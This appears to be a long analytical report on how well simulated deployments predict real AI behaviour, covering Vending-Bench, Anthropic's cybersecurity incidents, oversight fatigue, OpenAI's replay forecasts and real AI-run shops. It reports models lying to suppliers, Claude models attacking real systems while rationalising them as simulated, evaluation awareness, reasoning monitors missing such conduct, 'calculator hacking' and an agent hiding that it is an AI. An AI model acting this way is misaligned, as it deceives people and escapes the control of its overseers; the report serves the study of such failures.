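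Vending Times and TechRepublic both present $11,182 as Opus 5's result in competition, but it is the average from the solo test. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, separately reports the results of the Arena competition, in which Opus 5 came second.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Arena opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | About $7,000 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 |
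| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | About $7,400 | Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Claude Opus 5.5, Grok 4.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 |

The newer models in the table still lie. Opus 5.5 refused to collude, but in a solo run it multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. Andon Labs counts a false figure as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose. This rule is sensible because models often misremember prices.

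### The dispute over Claude Opus 5

The Arena results seem to contradict Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* (2026), which reports that Opus 5 "exhibits the lowest rates of deceptive behavior" of the models compared. The claim comes from an automated audit in which an investigator model tested Opus 5 twice in each of about 1,600 invented scenarios and another model judged its conduct.

Both findings can be true. The audit covers far more situations than a vending business, but it compares the model with Anthropic's other recent models, and a model can lie less often than its predecessors and still lie to suppliers. Anthropic describes the scores as useful mainly for comparing models. An average can also hide a problem in one setting. If 16 of the 1,600 scenarios involved rival businesses, lying in all of them would raise a model's overall rate of deception by only one percentage point.

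The audit had limited coverage of settings with several AI agents, which the Arena tests. Mythos 5 pointed this out when Anthropic had it review a draft of the assessment, and Anthropic plans to add such settings. The audit is also largely a simulation, so if Opus 5 was aware of graders without mentioning it, its good conduct may partly reflect that awareness.

Lukas Petersson, chief executive of Andon Labs, argues that a model's conduct is not safe just because the model knows it is in a simulation, TechFeed reports. One objection is that an honest person may bluff in a board game. Vending-Bench is similar in that the simulated suppliers lose nothing and the model is scored only on profit, so a lie there may reveal little about how the model would treat a real supplier.

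The game doesn't require lying. GPT-6 Astra had the highest solo balance in Andon Labs' September comparison, and Andon Labs reports that the model never lied. This shows only that models differ in the game, and the difference might not persist in real use.

A better argument for Petersson's view is that lying only in simulations is safe only if the model can reliably tell what is simulated. For the insurer, the harm from mistaken beliefs would be:

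```
extra violations = real claims × share the AI takes for simulated
                   × violation rate when it believes that
                 = 73,000 × 1% × 30%
                 = 219 a year
```

That is three times the 73 wrongful payments in the earlier example. The 1% and the 30% are invented, but AI models have made this kind of mistake.

### When the outside world was real

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September, added a fourth. In each test, a model had to retrieve secret data from a fictional target. The instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected.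 The runs lasted 10 to 34 hours.

In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. An internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, and wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica of the internet. It stopped as soon as it realised its mistake, but when Anthropic restarted it from earlier points in the run, it usually continued.

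Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead significantly less often. Believing that the environment is simulated therefore doesn't explain all of the incidents.

Anthropic first concluded that the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. It now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models said they believed, and describes their reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. Part of the evidence against Mythos 5 is that separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic also edited the record to make it clearer that the environment was not a simulation. Mythos 5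 then acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, and stopped only when the evidence that the environment was real was unambiguous.

The calculation for the insurer may therefore be too optimistic, because it treats the AI's belief as an honest mistake that happens in a fixed share of cases. An AI may be more likely to decide that a claim is simulated when it already has a reason to break the rule. Asking the AI to classify logs would not reveal this, because it has nothing to gain from a wrong answer. Anthropic cites Fable 5's price-fixing as an earlier example of the same biased reasoning, so its investigation supports Andon Labs on this point.

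The incidents were rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar severity, though its first scan flagged only 9.2 million as having signs of internet access. The models had been told to attack something as part of a test, and they ran without the safeguards that accompany released models. Anthropic considers such conduct unlikely in ordinary use. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these cases from an incident at the UK AI Security Institute, where the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

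The most useful finding for a governance layer is that a monitor reading the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught such behaviour reliably. The insurer's check on payments above £1,000 should likewise apply whether or not the AI thinks the money is real.

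Anthropic also recreated the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. The test therefore can't show how often they would do the same in a real system.

### Remedies and their limits

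Designers can make the simulated world more realistic by adding misdirected letters, irregular delays and customers who never reply. But models recognised Vending-Bench 2 as a simulation despite its late deliveries and dishonest suppliers, and designers can remove only the clues they know about. Making tests more like real work may also make it easier for an AI looking for an excuse to treat real work as a test.

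It may be more useful to measure how much awareness of the simulation affects the AI's conduct. The insurer could run the same seeds twice, telling the AI in only one version that it is in a simulation. If violations are equally rare in both, the AI's conduct probably doesn't depend much on what it believes, although it may have recognised the second version as a simulation too. Consistency is reassuring only when the conduct is good. Mythos 5 was also consistent, since clearer signs that a target was real barely changed what it did.

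Suppressing the AI's internal representation of being tested shows whether that awareness makes the AI look better or worse than it is. If violations rise, as they did for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, awareness was making the AI look better. If they fall, the AI was misbehaving because it thought nobody real was involved. But the method requires access to the model's internal activity, which a company that rents a model from a provider usually doesn't have. The suppression may also be incomplete, and the AI can still work out from the clues that it is in a simulation.

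Real settings avoid most of these problems, but they are slow and small. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real vending machines with more than 500 users, six language models and just over $14,000 in sales. Even if a single model had served 500 customers without a violation, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.6% on its violation rate, or 438 violations in the insurer's 73,000 claims.

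## How a real year differs from a simulated one

A simulated year usually holds constant several things that change in a real one, so even an AI that never suspected it was in a simulation could behave differently over a real year. The insurer's simulation uses one model, one set of tools and one scripted claims handler throughout. In deployment, all of these could change during the year, and so could the customers.

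### The AI system changes

An insurer that rents a model requests it by name, and the provider may switch that name to a newer model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines nine companies that serve their own models. DeepSeek's name "deepseek-chat" referred to ten documented releases in nineteen months, or about six a year. All nine companies also offer versioned names, but none gives outsiders a way to verify that the model answering them is the one in its safety report.

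A model's behaviour can change even when its version is supposed to be fixed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) found that one component of a bias halved in a Claude model that Anthropic documents as a fixed snapshot, while a related component stayed the same. The weights may not have changed, since the software that serves a model also affects its answers. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) ran the same experiment on the same dated version of GPT-4o eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The effect under study was strong in May and exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, though a fault in the test could also produce eight exact zeros.

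*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that a version of GPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in August 2025. In October, a model with the same name showed about the reverse ratio. A different team ran the August tests, but the older GPT-4o gave similar results both times, so the change of team probably doesn't explain the reversal.

The software around the model also changes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in March and April 2026, although the models stayed the same. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, and another added an instruction to keep answers short. The third was a bug that made the agent keep losing its earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Anthropic's internal tests did not reproduce the problems at first. A simulated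 year would probably have missed the bug, because a simulation that covers 365 days in a few hours never leaves a session idle for a real hour.

Many changes during a real year are deliberate, such as switching to a new model. An insurer that always used Anthropic's latest Opus model would have used four different models between February and July 2026, some of which behaved very differently in Andon Labs' tests. A simulated year with any one of them would have provided little evidence about the months when the insurer used the others.

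*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, proposes a simple measure of how much an update changes:

```
drift = share of saved requests for which the old and new versions
        choose different outcomes (answer, refuse, escalate or act)
```

Suppose the insurer reruns 1,000 saved claims after an update and 60 outcomes change. The update may not have caused these changes, because a model can give different answers to the same question. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again. As with paired runs, the insurer should first run the old version twice on the same claims and count how many outcomes change. Counting changed outcomes also misses changes in wording, such as a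 refusal letter that now gives the wrong reason.

### The world changes

MerchantBench's market follows real demand, but every run uses the same year. An AI tested on it a hundred times would encounter the same year's Spring Festival each time, and no change in the law after May 2026.

A stormy winter would increase the share of flood claims, and the insurer could correct for this by reweighting its results. A new law requiring a decision within five days would be harder to allow for, because the AI would have less time to wait for a plumber's report. Customers might also start sending their own AI agents to negotiate. In Emergence World, models behaved differently alongside different models, so results from human-like customers might not apply to negotiations with AI agents.

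During a real year, attackers also invent new methods. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) covers 116 papers published up to April 2026. In one kind of attack it describes, an agent reads a doctored document and saves something from it to memory, and the false memory affects unrelated work weeks later. None of the benchmarks in the survey tests attacks that build up across sessions. A simulated year would suit such a test well because the AI keeps its notes throughout, but it could include only attacks that someone has already invented.

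### Human oversight weakens

A scripted supervisor applies the same rule to every request, but people get tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked with a coding agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through each session, one request was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

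Anthropic sells the product and published these figures to explain why it was replacing human approval with the automated check. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. But data from real use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command, though most of these requests are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them.

Some effects of tiredness last, even though the tiredness itself may pass overnight. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without an approval request, and the share was growing about five percentage points every five weeks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let the agent work without any approval in about 20% of sessions, a share that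 rose with experience. In August, Anthropic made the automated check the default on several plans. A small team that relied on human approval in January could therefore have had a different governance layer by autumn.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that weak user review contributed to the damage in 105 of 290 reports of agents harming users' files. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but not what it would do. These reports can't show how often unreviewed work goes wrong, because people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

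Researchers disagree about how much of this behaviour is a lapse. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time and clicking through familiar requests. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) often reduced their oversight on purpose, to keep their attention for higher-stakes work, though some did so without noticing. The difference matters to the insurer because a claims handler who deliberately reduces oversight would still read a £50,000 claim with care, whereas one who approves out of habit might not. Anthropic's experiment suggests habit, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command.

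Over a longer period, reviewers may also lose the skill to review. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) connect AI agents to what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called the "irony of automation" in 1983, that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in. They also warn of a feedback loop in which a company trains its AI on the decisions of tired reviewers and the AI learns to treat bad requests as acceptable. Their paper argues from studies in several fields, and none of the measurements above tracks the same reviewers for a year.

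Suppose the insurer's AI requests 10 improper payments a month, and the share the handler catches falls steadily from 80% in January to 40% in December. The insurer makes two improper payments in January, six in December, and 48 over the whole year. A simulation in which the AI behaves the same way but a scripted handler always catches 80% would predict 24.

Staff departures can also create a review backlog in a real year, while a simulated supervisor who always answers the next day never has one. If three handlers each review ten claims a day and one leaves, the other two fall behind by ten claims a day. After 40 working days, 400 claims are waiting, unless the handlers have started to skim.

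### Customers and the monitored adapt

Once customers learn that the insurer pays claims under £1,000 within minutes, some will ask for £950 instead of £1,100. If the insurer lowers the limit to £800, claims may cluster just below that. In 2020, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the name *performative prediction* to this effect, in which a model or rule changes the data it is applied to. They call a rule *performatively stable* if it is still the best rule for the data it produces. The insurer might reach a stable limit by adjusting it repeatedly, but if customers react strongly to each change, the limit may never settle.

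In a simulated year with a fixed list of claims, the AI's decisions can't affect which claims arrive later, as they could in a real year. Some simulations include part of this feedback, such as MerchantBench, where a shop's rating affects its orders. But the designers had to decide how strongly customers respond.

Those who are monitored can adapt as well. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a compliance figure every six months for six years, or 12 rounds. The true figure, a share between 0 and 1, moves randomly by about two percentage points a round. The firm reports a figure and the number of cases behind it, either 1,000 or 100. In audited rounds, the auditor knows the true figure and flags the report if

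```
|reported − true| > 1.96 × √(reported × (1 − reported) ÷ cases)
```

If the reported figure is 50%, this allows a gap of about 3 points with 1,000 cases and about 10 points with 100. Burnat and Davidson tried five dishonest strategies against five audit policies, with 30 seeds each. The table shows three of the strategies.

| The firm's strategy | Audits every third round | A countermeasure |
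|---|---|---|
| Overstate by 5 points in every round | Caught at the first audit | None needed |
| Overstate by 5 points and use only 100 cases | Never caught | Require 500 cases: caught at the first audit |
| Overstate by 5 points only in rounds without an audit | Never caught | Keep a random schedule secret: caught in every run |

If the audit schedule had not been secret, the firm in the last row could have escaped all five policies. Burnat and Davidson tested two versions of the firm against a secret schedule, one that overstated every time and one that guessed when the audits would fall. The auditor caught both within about two rounds on average. The minimum of 500 cases also flags an honest firm that has few cases.

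No AI takes part in the benchmark, and both sides fix their complete plans before the first round. The benchmark therefore tests known tricks and doesn't show how a firm would discover new ones. It includes no profits or penalties, so it can't show whether cheating is profitable. Burnat and Davidson chose settings that would trigger each trick and did not fit those settings to any real platform. They also don't estimate how often firms behave this way.

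The insurer could test the third strategy with its real AI. If auditors always read the claims from the first Monday of the month, an AI with a year of notes might work this out. The insurer could build that schedule into the simulation and compare the violation rate on first Mondays with that on other days. Outsiders may also exploit the reviewers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers until they approve anything.

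### Extrapolating past day 365

Suppose a simulated year contains 78 violations. If they occurred at a constant rate of 6.5 a month, the best forecast for the next year is another 78. But if they rose by one a month, from one in January to twelve in December, the same trend would give 222 in the next year.

A slower rise is dangerous because one run can't reveal it. If violations grow by 2% a month, a year with 78 violations would have about 37 in the first half and 41 in the second, and chance alone often produces a larger gap. The next year would have about 99, and the fifth about 200.

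The designers of a simulated year largely decide what changes during it. If the model, the supervisor, the customers and the attacks all stay the same, the violation rate can rise only because of what accumulates inside the simulation, such as the AI's notes or a backlog. A flat rate then shows that this accumulation did no visible harm, but not what would happen under changes the designers left out.

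In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal show how much a simulation's result can depend on one assumption. They simulated 10,000 agents, each with its own probability of becoming misaligned at every step. Developers replaced any misaligned agents they detected with aligned ones, whose traits came from the current population. If many agents started with a probability close to zero, those most likely to drift soon disappeared and the decline in alignment slowed, but if few did, undetectable misalignment built up before this could happen. Clymer and colleagues examined the general claim that AI systems drift into misalignment after enough modifications, and think it is probably false for current AI agents.

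Extrapolation can fail even with an accurate measurement of the present rate. Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, tracked a public registry of tools for AI agents for 89 days. On a typical day, 1.47% of the entries changed. If every entry had the same chance of changing each day, 35.8% would have changed at least once within 30 days. The measured share was 11.9%. The most active 5% of entries produced 61% of the changes, while three-quarters never changed at all. A simulation that gave every tool the same daily chance of changing would therefore affect far too many tools, and would rarely contain one that changes every week. (The entries are descriptions of tools, and a tool can change its behaviour while its description stays the same. *ProbeID* (2026) repeated identical calls to live tools for 77 days and found seven that had changed.)

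### What a simulation can reveal about slow change

*Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) describes a simulation centred on gradual change. The model GPT-6 Luna makes the decisions for each of 100 farms according to a short written constitution. Barley farms trade with hops farms to make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to invest in growth.

After each round, 40 farms die. Farms that invested more are more likely to fill the empty places and pass on their constitutions. The model also revises every constitution to add useful observations, with a 25% chance of rewriting one principle from scratch. Chassang ran four starting constitutions ten times each, for 100 rounds.

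| Starting constitution | Share of beer given to humans | Total beer given |
|---|---|---|
| Give humans at least half | 13.9% | 2,371 |
| Also refuse to trade with farms that don't commit to giving | 21.6% | 3,412 |
| Also refuse farms that aren't selective about their own partners | 26.7% | 3,472 |
| Also give less and trade more freely when others give little | 33.0% | 4,334 |

Under the first three constitutions, the share fell to about 6% by the last 20 rounds. It also declined under the fourth, but stayed higher throughout. The farms seldom simply deleted the rule about giving. They usually weakened it, added conditions, or replaced it with notes about which seeds grew best. The insurer's AI doesn't reproduce, but its notes also have limited space, so useful facts about plumbers could crowd out a rule about escalation in the same way.

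The simulation also contradicted Chassang's first mathematical analysis, which predicted that the third constitution would survive because its followers refuse to trade with any rare newcomer who gives less. It outlasted the first two but then collapsed more steeply than they did. A test that ended before the collapse would have supported the wrong prediction. A second analysis, which allowed for repeated mutations in a small population, explained the collapse and suggested the fourth constitution.

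However, the simulation can't show how long such a decline would take in reality. Chassang chose the high rates of replacement and rewriting to save money, so 100 rounds don't correspond to any number of days. The design also creates the pressure towards selfishness, since a farm can't invest the beer it gives away. The comparison between constitutions is more informative, because the pressure was the same under all four.

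### Adding these processes to a simulator

A simulator could in principle include all of these changes, and some designers have started to add them. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a simulated robot through six rounds of upgrades with 15 seeds. When the robot installed every new version immediately, 60% of activations were unsafe by the last round. With checks before each upgrade, none were, and the robot still completed 67.4% of its tasks, compared with 72.9% without them. Running new versions alongside the old ones revealed the 40% of problems that isolated tests had missed. Some of the upgrades were deliberately harmful, so the 60% is not a forecast for real robots.

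To make such additions realistic, the insurer would need data on each process:

| Process | Data needed |
|---|---|
| Model updates | Dated records of every change to models, instructions and settings |
| Tool changes | Version histories, including which tools change often |
| New laws, prices and attacks | Records of past changes and how much warning each one gave |
| Tired or missing reviewers | The share of planted bad requests they catch, by workload and by month |
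| Customers who adapt | Claims from similar groups of customers under different rules |
| Gaming of audits | Violation rates under announced and surprise audits |

Some of this exists. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) turned the version histories of 515 tool servers into tests in which tools appear, disappear or change their inputs. Records of model updates are patchier. Abraham and Bucknall found that only two of nine providers flag safety-relevant changes in their release notes. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) suggests modelling reviewers' attention as a limited budget that each request reduces. The insurer would have to measure that budget in its own staff, because a rate from coders in one session may not apply to claims handlers over a year.

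Measuring each process separately still doesn't show how they interact. An update that makes the AI more cautious would produce more requests, which would tire the handlers sooner and might lead the insurer to raise the limit for automatic payments. Customers would then respond to the new limit. If the designers have to guess at each link, the result depends on their guesses, just as the hospital simulation's results depended on its assumed detection rates.

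Even without knowing how fast its handlers will tire, the insurer could repeat the simulated year with a handler who catches 80% of improper requests, then 40%, then 5%. If the total stays below its limit even at 5%, the speed of the decline matters little. If the total exceeds the limit at 40%, the insurer should plant improper requests throughout the real year to measure the catch rate, and act before it falls that far.

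## Checking simulated results against real deployments

The most direct check on a simulated year is to treat it as a forecast. Before deployment, the team records how many violations it expects, with a range, and doesn't change the prediction afterwards. It then deploys the same AI with the same governance layer, counts violations with the same grader, and publishes the forecast error regardless of the result.

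The forecast also needs a baseline for comparison. An insurer whose AI made 75 wrongful payments last year could predict 75 again this year without simulating anything, so a simulated year is worth running only if its forecast is closer to the actual number.

Acting on a forecast can make it look wrong. If a simulated year predicts 200 wrongful payments and the insurer then tightens its rules, a real total of 60 doesn't discredit the forecast. The insurer has to rerun the simulation with the new rules and fix the new forecast before comparing it with real results. Chance also limits the check, because there is only one real year to compare. A system that averages 73 wrongful payments a year will make between about 57 and 90 in most years, even if the errors are independent. A grader may also make more mistakes on synthetic logs than on real ones, so people should check a sample of both.

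### OpenAI's replay study

OpenAI has run a large test of this kind, though it tested replayed conversations rather than a simulated year. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

To forecast how GPT-5.4 would behave, the researchers took users' conversations with GPT-5.2, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had GPT-5.4 write the next reply. A language-model grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the forecast for each kind was the share of replies that showed it. The researchers then ran the same grader on about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations from the second and third weeks after release. The table shows six of the 20 categories, as cases per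 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Presenting made-up facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

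Across 60 forecasts (20 categories in three releases), predicted and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because some of these behaviours are over a hundred times as common as others, so any method that identifies the common ones will score well. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the replay forecast and about 0.87 for the assumption that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

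Replay predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts chosen because they had made earlier models misbehave. Where a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was right in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the hard prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, where no model had failed any of the prompts, so the test could not show a change. For smaller changes, replay was right in 8 of 14 cases and the hard prompts in 9, both little better than guessing.

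Replay did not beat the "no change" assumption overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising the real counts would be if the forecast were true. Replay scored better in 11 of 20 categories but worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66. Its poor forecast for made-up facts was enough by itself to make its average worse. Among the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay scored better in eight. That is encouraging, but nobody knows before deployment which categories will change that much.

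The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Replay predicted that this would become rarer with GPT-5.4, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now. A simulation can still find a failure even if it badly misjudges how common that failure will be. Applied retrospectively, replay would have discovered calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared.

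The researchers also changed their forecasts after first registering them. They registered the first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made their simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. They later corrected two mistakes in the figures for the rival methods, and the findings differ from version to version.

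| Version of the comparison | p-value against "no change" | p-value against hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts from before the release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, real results still unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections, real results known | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts that were made before deployment did not clearly beat either rival. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this and describe the final result against hard prompts as not confirmatory. Without the registered record, readers would have seen only the last row.

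### Environment error and input error

The study's most useful idea for other simulations is a way to find out where a forecast went wrong. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could replay its own conversations with GPT-5.4 again. This gives a third rate to set beside the forecast and the real one:

```
real rate ÷ forecast =
      (real rate ÷ rate when replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations)   environment error
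    × (rate when replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations ÷ forecast)    input error
```

The environment error is the gap in results when the model and conversations are the same, so apart from chance, it must come from the simulation's software and tools. The input error is the gap when the model and software are the same and only the conversations differ. The two errors can offset each other, as when one doubles a rate and the other halves it.

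Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from ChatGPT's own. They have since fixed this problem.

An insurer could separate its own sources of error in the same way. After three months of real use, it would run its simulator on the real claims. If the simulated violation rate now matched the real one, the invented claims had caused the error. If not, the cause would be the simulated tools, claims handler or other software. The insurer's input error would probably be larger than OpenAI's, because its customers are invented. Even real conversations become less useful with age. When Williams and colleagues replayed public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose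 from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

### Detection and simulated tools

Replay largely prevents AI systems from recognising a test. When asked to classify complete conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 98.9–100% of traditional tests as tests, depending on the type, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. The traditional tests had obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it misjudged often came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

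Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their tools depend on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an unreleased model on the live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model imitate the tools, using about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff worked with a coding agent. A language-model judge saw a real and a simulated continuation of each session and had to pick the real one.

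At first the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, once the tool simulator could consult four things:

- the original session
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time
- a database of past tool responses
- read-only versions of network services

The judge and the tool simulator both ran on GPT-5.4, so a different judge might still spot the difference. The original session also helps less when the new model departs from it, which would often happen under a governance layer that blocks actions.

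### Why this does not validate a simulated year

Replay tests single replies to real messages, so it can't show whether a simulation gets a year of accumulated consequences right. Errors can compound. If a fraud takes three steps and the simulation underestimates the rate of each by a factor of 1.5, it underestimates the fraud rate by a factor of about 3.4.

The real results also cover only two weeks, and a forecast that holds in the second and third weeks of a deployment may not hold in the fortieth. Within a single deployment, misbehaviour rates typically varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, though OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during that time. The data also exclude business customers and conversations with attached files, which would make up most of an insurer's work.

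Rare failures are a further limit. OpenAI does not expect replay to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

### Simulated shops and real ones

The closest thing to a real counterpart of a simulated year is a series of small businesses run by AI models, which began soon after the Vending-Bench simulation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat the human baseline on average in Vending-Bench, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Vending-Bench and Project Vend*. Anthropic then had the newer Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real office shop. The shop lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the model for the job.

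Customers messaged the model on Slack and talked it into giving them discount codes and free goods. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that costs $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the model announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

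In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase that used newer models and better tools. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most effective changes was a simple rule requiring the model to check prices and delivery times before quoting them.

Anthropic also added an AI "chief executive" that had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both gave up all of the revenue from a sale. A governance score that counted only discounts would have shown a large improvement and missed these losses. The chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its blind spots.

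The two agents were also ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such deals. After a report of shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) describes similar trouble with the company's seven office machines, none of which made a meaningful profit. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the new credit. Some customers copied the profile of an Andon Labs employee and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to complete every purchase.

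In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to larger businesses. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that an AI called Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. They appear to have been right, since Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (September 2026) describes a shop with no customers that was losing money fast.

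Luna also managed people. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote. According to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026), Luna only recommended the dismissal, and humans reviewed it and carried it out. *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* (daily.dev) adds that Luna chose not to tell job candidates it was an AI when it judged that this would put them off.

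A café in Stockholm run by Mona, an agent built on Google's Gemini, had a similar start. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Mona also bought 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona forgot earlier orders once they had left its context window. By May, the café had made $5,700 in sales and had less than $5,000 of its budget left (Associated Press, 2026), down from an original $21,000 (Landymore, 2026).

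The café also shows that a short pilot can mislead. In its first two weeks it took in about $4,659 (PYMNTS, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*), or about $333 a day. By November most days brought fewer than ten purchases, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Ten purchases would have to average about $33 each to match the opening weeks' daily revenue. On many days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

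### What the simulation anticipated

Some of these failures had appeared in Vending-Bench first, and others had no counterpart there.

| Failure | In Vending-Bench | In the real businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Losing track of facts | A model thought an order had arrived before it had | Mona reordered goods; Luna forgot its own policy |
| Spiralling into a crisis | A model tried to contact the FBI about a $2 fee | The office shopkeeper claimed to be a person in a blue blazer and alerted security |
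| Lying | Models lied to suppliers to get lower prices | Models invented tools, staff and a safety inspection to satisfy people |
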